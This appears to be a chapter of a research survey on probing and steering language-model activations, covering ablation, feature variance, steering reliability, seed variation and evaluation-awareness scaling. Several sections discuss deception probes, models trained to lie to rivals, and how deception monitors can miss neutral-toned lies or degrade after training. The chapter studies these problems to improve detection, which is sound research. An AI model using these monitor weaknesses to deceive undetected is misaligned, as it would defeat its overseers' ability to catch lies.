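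### Removing a property

A property that the task doesn't require might still affect what the network does. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) tested this in BERT, a model that predicts missing words, by removing the property and checking whether the output changed. For example, the iterative nullspace projection described earlier can remove part-of-speech information from BERT's activations. It deletes the directions of successive linear probes until new probes do no better than a baseline. If BERT's word-prediction layer makes worse predictions from the altered activations, this is evidence that its predictions depended on that information.

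Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how important the property was for predicting words. High probe accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether the model used the property. They also applied their method to BERT's individual layers and reinterpreted earlier probing studies, which had treated the layers as successive stages of grammatical analysis.

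These experiments are several years old, and the networks were small by current standards. Later work has focused on whether the removal step works as intended. It can remove too much, which may harm the output for reasons unrelated to the property. For instance, the repeated projection deletes far more dimensions from BERT than *LEACE* does.

Deleting a direction can also remove too little. In Jayabahu's game, a model tells a secret bit to allies and its opposite to rivals. Jayabahu deleted the direction of the better truth probe, the one fitted on both kinds of trial, from the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model. The model continued to answer allies truthfully, but a new probe still recovered the bit with an AUROC of 1.000. Because the bit was still in the activations, the truthful answers don't show that the model didn't use it.

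Deleting up to eight directions at layer 32 lowered a new probe's AUROC to about 0.6, still slightly above what probes reached on shuffled labels, and the model's answers didn't change. Jayabahu therefore draws no conclusion from any of the deletions about whether the model uses the property. Unchanged answers are informative only if the property has been removed, and even a linear probe's failure wouldn't fully prove that, because a later layer could use a nonlinear trace.

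### Small signals that matter

A property can also matter a great deal to a network's output while having only a small effect on its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. Each feature had its own output, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

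In the layer just before the output, both features play the same role, because one linear step turns each of them into an answer. Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the variance in this layer each feature explained, by using the feature's value to predict the activations. For a feature $f$ with two equally common values, the best prediction is the average activation for each value. If these averages differ by $\delta_f$ and the activations have total variance $V$ (the sum over all coordinates), the share explained is

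$$R^2_f = \frac{\lVert\delta_f\rVert^2}{4V}$$

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature around 5%. The formula implies that the easy feature's mean difference was at least three times as long as the hard feature's. The network could still output both features perfectly because its output layer can put larger weights on a smaller signal.

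The small signal also had a causal effect. Lampinen and colleagues added or subtracted multiples of each feature's mean difference while the network ran. Moving along the easy direction could reverse the network's answer about the easy feature on every list without affecting its answers about the hard one. Moving along the hard direction could likewise reverse only the answers about the hard feature, unless the change was extremely large. Reversing those answers took a smaller change because the hard feature's two groups of activations lay closer together.

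Many common measurements nevertheless give the larger signal more weight. Suppose every list in one group has both features and no list in the other group has either. If the two directions are perpendicular and the easy feature explains ten times as much variance, it accounts for 91% of the squared length of the mean activation difference. A researcher interpreting this difference would see mostly the easy feature, even though both features differ completely between the groups.

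*Principal components*, the directions along which activations vary most, are affected for the same reason. A plot of the first two components showed two clusters that corresponded exactly to the easy feature, and the hard feature was not visible. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. Training a network on additional easy features pushed the hard one into even later components.

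Similarity scores between networks can be even more misleading. *Representational similarity analysis* measures the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, then compares one network's distances with another's. Two inputs that differ in the easy feature are much further apart than two that differ only in the hard one, so the easy feature dominates the comparison. A network trained on both features looked much like one trained only on the easy feature and very unlike one trained only on the hard feature. Some networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy ones. Results were qualitatively similar with cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance.

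The size of a feature's signal partly reflects when the network learned it. Networks usually learn easy features first, and training the network on the hard feature first reduced the gap between the two signals. A network can also represent a complicated feature in more ways than a simple one. To work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check for each of the two cases, or it can check that at least one input is on and that not both are. These methods spread the feature's variance over different intermediate quantities. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to all such quantities.

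In the same experiment, the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned that feature, and it grew fastest while the network was learning the hard one. A researcher who compared checkpoints and saw only the growing mean difference might infer that the network was still improving at the easy feature, although its accuracy on that feature had stopped changing. A linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

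Large signals are not always simple, so one also cannot correct for the bias by assuming that they are. In a test with images of single objects, shape took up the most variance in a ResNet, even though it was the feature the network learned most slowly. Colour took up the most variance in a similar network without shortcut connections. Features with more possible values also tended to take up more variance.

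Training a probe on labels for the hard feature avoids much of this problem, but only if the researcher already suspects that the feature is there. Even then, the probe may fail, because a system can use information without storing it in a form that is easy to read. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of *homomorphic encryption*, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it. The computation depends on the content throughout, but every intermediate result is scrambled, so a simple probe would find nothing. Such computation is very slow, and nobody has suggested that trained networks work this way.

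### What steering can show

Ablation, which removes a direction from the activations, tests whether the output needs whatever lies along it. Steering adds the direction instead:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where $d$ has length 1 and $\alpha$ is the dose. If a later component reads the activation with weights $r$, steering changes what it receives by $\alpha\,(r\cdot d)$. The accuracy of a probe, by contrast, depends on the mean difference $\delta$ and the spread $\Sigma$, and the weights $r$ appear nowhere in its formula. Reading a property well and controlling the output are therefore different achievements, and the same direction need not be best for both.

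Steering with a probe's weights can change a model's output even if nothing in the model reads the property. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, the group averages differ by $(1, 0)$ and the best probe has weights $(1, -0.9)$. The second coordinate carries no information about the property by itself, and the probe uses it only to cancel noise. Suppose a later component reads only this coordinate. Adding $\alpha$ times the probe's weights changes the component's input by $-0.9\alpha$, which may change the output. Adding a multiple of the mean difference leaves the component's input unchanged.

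Any large enough change to the activations is likely to affect the output, so researchers compare the chosen direction with random ones. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, made this comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Luikham told the model to be honest or to deceive in the instructed setting, and gave it only a reason to deceive in the spontaneous setting. For each setting, Luikham computed the mean difference in activations between deceptive and honest responses, then steered the model along that direction while it wrote new responses.

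One test used spontaneous scenarios in which the model had originally made something up. Steering away from deception made 97% of these responses honest when it used the direction from the instructed setting, and 86% when it used the direction from the spontaneous setting. Random directions made 35% honest on average, so a push in an arbitrary direction can also cause some of these changes. The differences between ordinary activations that Minder and colleagues used would be a stricter baseline than random directions.

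The set of scenarios was small (the percentages would fit 28 and 25 out of 29), but that doesn't easily explain so large a gap. Luikham selected scenarios whose first response was deceptive. If the model's answers vary from run to run, some second responses might have been honest without steering, so steering may not account for all of the 35%. Another language model judged the responses, and its ratings of fabrication agreed with a person's in 85% of a checked sample.

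High doses also make the results harder to interpret. In Luikham's experiment, coefficients above 1 made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text and made its responses less coherent. A damaged model may stop deceiving because it can no longer write a convincing lie. In Jayabahu's game, both directions tested at layer 24 completely controlled the answer at high doses, which hid the fact that one was much more effective at lower doses.

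Steering also usually pushes every input the same way, which can create a bias towards one answer. Jayabahu steered an instructed Qwen2.5-14B model in the version of the game where it has to infer the secret bit, using the direction of the probe fitted on ally trials. Increasing the dose from its negative to its positive end had opposite effects on truthfulness towards rivals:

| Secret bit | Truthful answers, negative dose | Truthful answers, positive dose |
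|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 68.9% |
| 0 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

The model answered 1 more often whatever the bit was. That answer is true when the bit is 1 (first row) and false when it is 0 (second row), so a researcher who tested only trials with a bit of 1 would have mistaken the change for a gain in honesty.

The pattern also doesn't show whether the model uses the secret bit. The push might change the value of the bit that later layers use, or it might only make one answer more likely. If the model encoded the bit and then reversed it for a rival, a push towards 1 before the reversal should produce more answers of 0. The opposite happened, so the direction may have more to do with the answer than with the bit. Jayabahu leaves both explanations open because steering alone cannot show how later layers respond.

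Even when intervening on a direction clearly changes a behaviour, the behaviour may not depend on that direction alone. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a strong intervention can overwhelm other parts of the network that normally contribute. They also note that researchers usually find directions with methods such as regression and principal components, so they may confirm a large signal with a causal test but never find a smaller one that matters just as much.

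### The better readout can be the weaker lever

In Jayabahu's game, steering along the better truth probe's direction usually changed the model's answers less than steering along the ally-fitted probe's direction. Jayabahu steered an instructed Gemma-2-9B along each probe's weights at layer 32 and measured how often the model answered rivals truthfully when the secret bit was 1. Across the range of doses, this rate varied only between 37% and 52% with the better probe's direction, compared with 16% to 93% with the ally-fitted probe's.

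Adding the better probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma, which lied to rivals every time, produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation. The direction had more effect in a reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B, where a very large dose made 57% of the answers truthful on trials with a bit of 1, but the ally-fitted direction reached 100% at half that dose.

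At layers 8 and 16 of the instructed Gemma model, the two probes had almost the same weights, and steering along their directions had similar effects. At layers 24 and 32, the weights had diverged and the ally-fitted direction had the stronger effect. At layer 40 of 42, the weights differed most, but neither direction had much effect, perhaps because only two layers remained for the change to influence. Jayabahu did not test this explanation. A failure to steer at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a property.

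A plausible reason for the overall pattern is that the ally-fitted probe, whose labels match both the truth and the prescribed answer, learned something close to the answer. Steering along its direction would then affect the output more directly. Using probe weights for steering may also contribute, because weights that separate the truth from other signals don't necessarily point in the direction the activations move when the secret bit changes. Steering along the difference in mean activations between the bit's two values, with the speaker's role and the prescribed answer balanced, would help separate these explanations.

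Luikham found a similar split between token positions. Probes for spontaneous deception worked best on response tokens, with an AUROC of 0.981, and reached only 0.604 at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. Yet the most effective steering directions came from that last prompt token. The direction from the instructed setting raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, and the direction from the spontaneous setting raised it to 46.

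These results are compatible because a difference in means can provide a useful steering direction even if it is too small, relative to the spread of the activations, for a probe to classify individual cases. Luikham scaled every direction to the same length before applying it, so a faint difference could have as large an effect as a strong one. The scaling also gave the steered model a much larger signal than it would normally compute, so the experiment does not show that the faint signal caused the original deception.

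The best source of training examples also differed between probing and steering. Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred almost perfectly to instructed deception, with an AUROC of 0.999, while the best transfer in the other direction reached 0.918. In steering, directions from the instructed setting generally worked better in both settings, although the spontaneous direction was slightly better at changing how often the model spontaneously left out relevant facts. These results all come from one model and from scenarios that another language model wrote.

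When Luikham computed the two settings' directions from response tokens at layer 35, their cosine was about 0.5. At the last prompt token, it was 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission, the latter about as low as for random directions. Directions from that position still steered the model in both settings. This suggests that quite different changes to the activations can produce the same kind of response, though the comparison isn't exact because the cosines come from a slightly later layer than the ones steered. Luikham also cites a 2026 study by Galeone and colleagues in which the direction that showed whether a model knew about a subject was perpendicular to the one that made it refuse to answer questions about that subject.

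### Prediction may be enough for a monitor

Someone who wants to detect deception may not need to know which information the model uses. Engineers who build brain–machine interfaces decode neural activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb. Ritchie and colleagues observe that these engineers pay little attention to whether the brain decodes its own signals in the same way, and draw no conclusions about how it works. Their decoder is good if the limb moves as the person intends. Similarly, a deception monitor is good if it flags deceptive responses and few others. Luikham's probe on response tokens would be the natural choice for monitoring, although directions from the prompt steered the model better.

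On this view, much of the criticism of probes is about how researchers name and explain them. A probe that responds to a by-product of deception could still be a useful warning sign, but only if it kept predicting deception after deployment, in conversations that differ from its training data.

The work on small signals gives one reason a deception monitor may fail. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a network's activations, using labels that an easy and a hard feature predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. A monitor may similarly learn to detect dramatic language if it predicts the training labels as well as actual deception does, because dramatic language is the larger signal. The monitor would then miss a lie told in a neutral tone, even if the model represented the lie clearly enough for another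 probe to find.

Whether the model uses a signal may also affect how long a monitor keeps working. If the output doesn't depend on a signal, further training can weaken or move it without hurting the model's performance. Jayabahu cites a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUROC of deception probes on unfamiliar kinds of data fell to 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning that didn't involve the probes. The drop doesn't show that the models hadn't used the original signal, and signals that a model does use can also change. Either way, developers would have to retest a monitor on known cases of deception after each round of training, because its earlier accuracy would no longer be a reliable guide.

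## How many inputs and models does a claim about a group need?

Suppose that a probe's scores in one condition form a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the mean in a second condition is 0.5. This could happen if every prompt in the second condition scored 0.5 higher than it otherwise would, or if 5% of the prompts scored 10 higher and the rest didn't change. With 1,000 prompts in each condition, a t-test (the standard test for a difference between means) would give overwhelming evidence of a difference in both cases, with statistics of about 11 and 6. Other statistics can easily distinguish the two cases.

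| Second condition | Every prompt shifts by 0.5 | 5% of prompts shift by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| AUROC between the conditions | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy with the best single cut-off | 60% | 52.5% |

A histogram would show the second case as a small separate bump near 10. A researcher who saw it would ask what those few prompts have in common, rather than why the model responds to the condition in general.

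Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare trials on which a person did or didn't report seeing a stimulus. *Using multivariate decoding to go beyond contrastive analyses in consciousness research* (Sandberg, Andersen and Overgaard, 2014) simulated three components of a brain signal. The component with the largest average difference occurred on only some of the "seen" trials. Another had a smaller average difference but was consistently larger on "seen" trials, so it better predicted whether the stimulus was seen on a single trial. The first would rank higher in a test on averages, although the second is the better candidate for a correlate of awareness.

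Even a full histogram of each condition can hide what happened to individual prompts. Suppose that scores start as a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each prompt's score changes from $x$ to $0.5 - x$. The new scores form a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, just as if every score had risen by 0.5. But scores fell for the 40% of prompts that started above 0.25. Detecting this requires comparing each prompt's scores in both conditions. That is possible when the conditions are two instructions or two models, but not when they are true and false sentences, because no sentence belongs to both groups.

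### Inputs on which steering reverses

Steering experiments allow this comparison, because a researcher can run every prompt with and without the added vector. Early studies mostly reported the average effect. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on each prompt separately, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions and two chat models. Each question has two options, only one of which shows a target behaviour. The steering vector was the mean difference in activations between the two options, taken at the answer token.

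They added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its length, and recorded the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for the target option minus its score for the other. The slope of a line fitted to these seven values is the prompt's *steerability*. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it is meant to promote.

On datasets where steering worked well, the slopes formed a single but wide cluster. Where it worked less well, they often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the prompts.

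Part of the variation came from the letters labelling the options. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that the target option was A as often as B, which removes the letter from the mean difference. But the vector could still have a stronger effect when the target option was A or when it was B, depending on the dataset. The letter, together with whether the target answer was "Yes" or "No", explained much of the variance in some datasets and little in others.

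Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used a simpler measure, the share of prompts that are *anti-steerable*, meaning that their logit difference falls when the vector is added once. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average effect was positive, but about a third of all prompts were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across 36 datasets.

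This share should be reported with the size of the effects. A vector with only tiny, irregular effects would lower the logit difference for about half of the prompts, so a share of 50% may mean that steering has almost no effect. Two well-separated clusters of effects, one on each side of zero, would be much stronger evidence of a real reversal.

Braun and colleagues also found a warning sign in the activations. Let $\delta_i$ be the activation difference for question $i$ and $\delta$ the average over $N$ questions. If every $\delta_i$ has length 1, then

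$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\delta_i,\delta) = \frac{\delta\cdot\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert} = \lVert\delta\rVert$$

so the length of the average equals the average cosine between the individual differences and their mean. An average of length 0.9 requires close agreement, while a length of 0.2 means that most questions have differences nearly at right angles to the mean. Rescaling $\delta$ to a standard length, as many studies do, discards this information.

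Steering was more reliable on datasets where the individual differences agreed in direction and where the two sets of activations overlapped less along $\delta$. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on the same experiments, Joschka Braun (2026) concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit this explanation, but the experiments did not independently establish what a better representation would be.

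Stronger steering doesn't solve the problem. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of its prompts barely responded at ordinary strengths. At a strength of 8, the logit difference almost always changed, but the model's text often became incoherent or drifted off topic. The paper also calls these prompts "anti-steerable", but it means that steering has little effect on them, so its quarter isn't comparable with Braun and colleagues' third.

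### Many prompts, one network

For a claim about a training method, each training run is one independent observation. Testing one network on more prompts doesn't add observations, because another network trained the same way might give a different result.

Suppose a researcher trains $M$ networks and tests each on $N$ fresh prompts. The variance of the overall average is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{input}}^2}{MN}$$

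where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of the true score between runs and $\sigma_{\text{input}}$ is the standard deviation between prompts within a run. Increasing $N$ shrinks only the second term.

For example, suppose probe accuracy is about 80%, which makes $\sigma_{\text{input}}$ 40 percentage points, and suppose $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 3 points. With one run and 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 3.0 points. With ten runs and 1,000 prompts each, it is 1.0 point, although the total number of prompts is the same. If two equally good training methods had one run each, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. A researcher who counted only the prompts would calculate 0.6 points instead and might report a 4-point gap as highly significant.

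A single run also provides no estimate of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, so the researcher can't tell how serious the problem is, and it can be very serious. In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, changing the training settings was enough to make ally-fitted probes score above chance on one copy of a Llama model and below chance on another copy of the same model.

A claim about one particular network doesn't require testing more models. A developer who wants to know whether a probe works on its deployed model needs a varied set of prompts.

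To measure variation between runs, researchers repeat training with different *random seeds*, the numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. The claims they can make depend on which stage of training they repeat. Ten fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model show how much fine-tuning varies, but all ten inherit whatever is peculiar to that model.

Repeating pretraining is expensive, so most studies that do it are small. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At many points during training, they trained probes on seven language tasks, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic. Probe scores changed similarly across seeds, improving mostly early in training, and larger models scored higher.

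Models trained with different seeds had similar averages but often answered individual questions differently. van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' multiple-choice answers using Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By the end of training, $\kappa$ between seeds was only about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be with four equally common answers, two seeds gave the same answer on about 63% of questions.

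Two of the ten training runs at 410 million parameters also went wrong, with sudden jumps in the loss and lower accuracy. At that rate, someone who trained a single model of this size would have a one-in-five chance of getting an abnormal run. If they compared two training methods with one run each, and both methods failed this often, there would be a 36% chance that at least one run was abnormal.

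These results are reassuring about probe scores for basic properties of language. They are weaker evidence about deception or evaluation awareness, which nobody measured in these small models. The study compared only probe scores across seeds and did not test whether the probes found corresponding directions.

### What a group mean above chance shows

Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, argue that testing whether average accuracy exceeds chance supports a much weaker conclusion than users of the test suppose. The brain studies that Guassi Moreira and Silvers describe use this test, and it seems natural to apply it to the probe accuracies of several networks.

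The argument depends on the difference between estimated and true accuracy. An estimate from a limited test set can fall below 50% by chance, but the true accuracy of a probe trained and tested under the same conditions can't, because accuracy here measures information, which can't be negative. A coordinate that rises in one person and falls in another is equally useful for decoding in both, as long as each person has their own classifier.

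If no member of a population can have a true accuracy below chance, the population average can equal chance only if every member is at chance. Rejecting the hypothesis that the average equals chance therefore shows only that some members are above chance. For example, if one network in ten had a true accuracy of 80% and the rest were at chance (50%), the average would be 53%. With enough networks, a t-test would detect this difference, even though the property is decodable in only a tenth of them.

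A t-test on activation differences doesn't have this problem, because the differences have signs. If half the population has a positive difference and the other half an equally large negative one, the average is zero. In simulations by Allefeld and colleagues, the t-test on accuracies was more likely to give a significant result when people's activation differences were less consistent, even when those differences averaged zero.

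They propose testing the *prevalence* $\gamma$, the share of the population in which the property is decodable. Their test uses the lowest accuracy $m$ among the $N$ members studied. Let $p(m)$ be the probability that a member without the information scores at least $m$ by luck. A member with the information scores at least $m$ with some unknown probability, which can't exceed 1. If the prevalence is at most $\gamma_0$, the probability that all $N$ members score at least $m$ is therefore at most

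$$\big[(1-\gamma_0)\,p(m) + \gamma_0\big]^N$$

If this is below the significance level $\alpha$, the researcher can conclude that the prevalence exceeds $\gamma_0$. Solving for the largest such value gives

$$\gamma_0 = \frac{\alpha^{1/N} - p(m)}{1 - p(m)}$$

Even when every member is so far above chance that $p(m)$ is practically zero, the bound is only $\alpha^{1/N}$. At the 5% level, three successful training runs show that the property is decodable in more than 37% of such runs. The bound rises to 55% with five runs and 74% with ten. Allefeld and colleagues suggest that a "typical" result should mean one that holds in most runs, which takes at least five runs to show. Showing that it holds in more than 90% takes 29. These figures assume that the runs are a random sample, so they don't apply to a few well-known models that a researcher happened to have available.

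The test gives only a lower bound, not an estimate, and one member with a low score can make that bound too low to be useful even if the other members are far above chance. In neural networks, chance may also be the wrong baseline, since probes on untrained networks often beat it. Even if every network in the group were above chance, that would not show that training had any effect. To test what training added, a researcher could replace $p(m)$ with the share of untrained networks that score at least $m$.

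Allefeld and colleagues' argument also doesn't cover a probe trained in one condition and tested in another, because such a probe's true accuracy can be below chance. In the secret-bit game, four of the six ally-fitted probes scored below chance, with AUROCs under 0.06, while the other two scored above 0.8. The individual scores matter more than the mean for transferred probes, since someone who saw only the mean AUROC of 0.31 would think these probes were moderately reversed.

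### Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size, and they suggest using this law to forecast the behaviour of larger models. They count 15 models from four families in the abstract, but apart from the Qwen family, which they excluded, they name ten: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS.

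They built mean-difference probes at every layer, as Nguyen and colleagues had done, and used them to score 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. They plotted $\lvert\text{AUROC} - 0.5\rvert$ at each model's best layer against the model's parameter count and drew a smoothed trend line. The paper doesn't report an exponent or how well a power law fits.

A power law can't hold indefinitely for |AUROC − 0.5|, because this quantity can't exceed 0.5. If it were 0.1 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.3 for one with 70 billion, a power law through these points would reach 0.5 at about 500 billion parameters and predict impossible AUROCs for larger models. Taking the absolute value also means that a probe with an AUROC of 0.2 counts as evidence of awareness just as much as one with 0.8.

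Several features of the design could contribute to an upward trend:

- *Vector width.* Larger models usually have longer activation vectors. As in the earlier example with many small shifts, extra coordinates can raise a probe's accuracy even if each one carries no more information than before. Neuroscientists face the same issue, and Sandberg and colleagues cite a study in which two brain regions decoded motion equally well only with equal numbers of voxels.
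- *Layer selection.* Larger models usually have more layers to choose from. But with no signal at all, luck would put the best of 80 independent layers only about 0.02 further from 0.5 than the best of 20, so it could explain only a small rise.
- *Few models per family.* Only Gemma has more than two sizes, so much of the trend compares models from different developers. The largest Gemma model was an outlier.

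Chaudhary and colleagues also chose a classification threshold on the same prompts they used for scoring. This would inflate a reported accuracy, but it can't explain the trend, because AUROC doesn't use a threshold.

The exclusion of Qwen is a more serious concern. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded it partly because of reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark material in training, and partly because of the models' "anomalous awareness patterns". Their appendix shows that awareness in Qwen did not increase with size as they had expected. Removing a family partly because it doesn't fit the pattern makes the remaining families look more consistent. The measurement was also sensitive to formatting, since GPT-OSS-20B had a much higher peak with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

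Several checks would help separate these explanations. Projecting every model's activations at random onto the same number of dimensions would control for width, and running the analysis on untrained networks of each size would show how much of the trend comes from the architecture. Choosing the layer on separate prompts would remove the selection effect. To control for family, a researcher could fit

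$$\log\lvert\text{AUROC}-0.5\rvert = a_{\text{family}} + k\,\log(\text{parameters})$$

with a separate constant for each family, so that $k$ depends only on comparisons within families. The single GPT-OSS model would then contribute nothing to $k$. A forecast could be tested by leaving out the largest model in each family and predicting its score.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the analysis with more model sizes per family. The table gives the highest AUROC across layers and the position of the layer where it occurs, from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end, with values ordered from the smallest model to the largest.

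| Family | Billions of parameters | AUROC at the best layer | Position of the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 | 0.33, 0.96, 0.97, 0.56, 0.02, 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 | 0.89, 0.98, 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 | 0.38, 0.43 |

No family shows a steady rise. Manek reports no confidence intervals, but with 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC around 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.026. The difference between the two largest Qwen models could easily be noise, but the fall in Gemma is too large to be. This standard error covers only the choice of prompts. There is only one training run at each size, so we can't tell how much of the fall is due to size and how much to quirks of the three networks.

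Manek also tested whether the models had memorised the scoring prompts and found no sign of it in any family, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen. The study used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 instead of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, so it is not an exact replication, but it does show that the proposed law isn't universal.

Manek suggests that larger models may represent the evaluation context more abstractly and make it available earlier. The result for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model points to a simpler explanation. The model has 48 layers, so the best probe's position of 0.021 is the first layer, and Manek reads each layer's activations before its attention step. Taken literally, this means the probe read token vectors before any information had moved between positions. Its score could then reflect only which tokens a prompt contains. The probe's direction came from the activation at an answer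 letter, which at that stage depends only on the letter. An AUROC of 0.754 from such a probe would be evidence about vocabulary or format rather than awareness.

Later work is consistent with a weaker relationship with size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared how well open models detect evaluations across 37 runs. AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, which would add up to about 0.17 over the 250-fold range that Chaudhary and colleagues studied. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, so it could matter as much as that entire increase in size.

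Probe scores can also follow a smooth law within a model family. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes on labelled data in models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and measured probe error as $1 - \text{AUROC}$. This error can keep shrinking by a constant factor, whereas the distance from 0.5 cannot keep growing by one because AUROC cannot exceed 1. For seven Qwen 2.5 models, the errors lay along a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

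Manek found no steady trend in this same family. The scaling laws were derived for judgements of truth, using probes trained on labelled examples, while Manek studied evaluation awareness by transferring a mean difference from one set of prompts to another. Training probes on labelled examples of evaluation awareness in the same Qwen models, with format balanced across the labels, would show whether the property or the type of probe explains the different results.

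## Can a difference of degree show a defect of kind?

If a truth probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on one model and 0.80 on another, the scores differ in degree. Researchers sometimes explain such a gap as a difference in kind. On this view, the lower-scoring model has something else in place of the right representation, such as a set of surface cues, or several disconnected pieces where there should be one. A faint or noisy version of the right representation would be only a difference in degree.

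Lower probe accuracy is consistent with both a difference of degree and a defect of kind. Suppose a network marks whether sums are correct, and half of the sums are about objects and half about animals. In a *unified* network, one coordinate marks correctness for every sum. In a *split* network, one coordinate does this for objects and another for animals, and each coordinate carries only noise on the other kind of sum. If correct and incorrect sums differ by $d$ standard deviations on the relevant coordinate, the best linear probe has an accuracy of $\Phi(d/2)$ on the unified network. On the split network, the probe has to add the two coordinates, and the combined noise lowers its accuracy to $\Phi(d/(2\sqrt{2}))$.

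| Network | Shift $d$ | Probe trained and tested on all sums | Probe trained on objects, tested on animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | 2 | 84% | 84% |
| Unified, weaker | 1 | 69% | 69% |
| Split | 2.83 | 84% | 50% |
| Split, weaker | 1.41 | 69% | 50% |

A fall in probe accuracy from 84% to 69% could mean that the signal is weaker or that it is split, and two networks that both score 84% could be organised quite differently. In this example, testing the probe on the other kind of sum distinguishes the split network from the unified one, but with real activations a confound in the training sentences could also stop a probe from transferring. The split network isn't obviously defective, since it marks both kinds of sum as well as the unified one does, so a researcher who calls it defective has to say what it will get wrong.

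### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes a claim of this kind about neural networks in general. Its main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces an image that records everything the network does.

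One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Visitors saw 15 images and picked the ones they liked, and the site mutated and recombined the networks behind them to make the next 15. The networks started small and gained units and connections over time. One long series of choices produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then took a network of the same shape with random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two images look identical.

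Because every input is a position, each hidden unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture, pixel by pixel. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The whole network has only 24 distinct unit pictures. In the trained network, the unit pictures are irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the face don't match until the output layer.

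Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the face and usually breaks its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose the printed examples to show both networks at their best and published the rest.

They call the trained network's representation *fractured* and *entangled*. It is fractured if the network splits one concept into disconnected pieces, as when separate computations draw the left and right halves of a symmetric face. It is entangled if features that should vary independently affect each other. In another trained network, for example, weights that changed an apple's size also changed its stem. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent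 features apart. The *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* holds that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured, entangled representations, even when the network performs excellently.

Kumar and colleagues found the difference by examining every unit and many weights in single networks, not by comparing group averages. A probe for colour on the last hidden layer would do about equally well on both networks, since their output layers already compute nearly the same colours.

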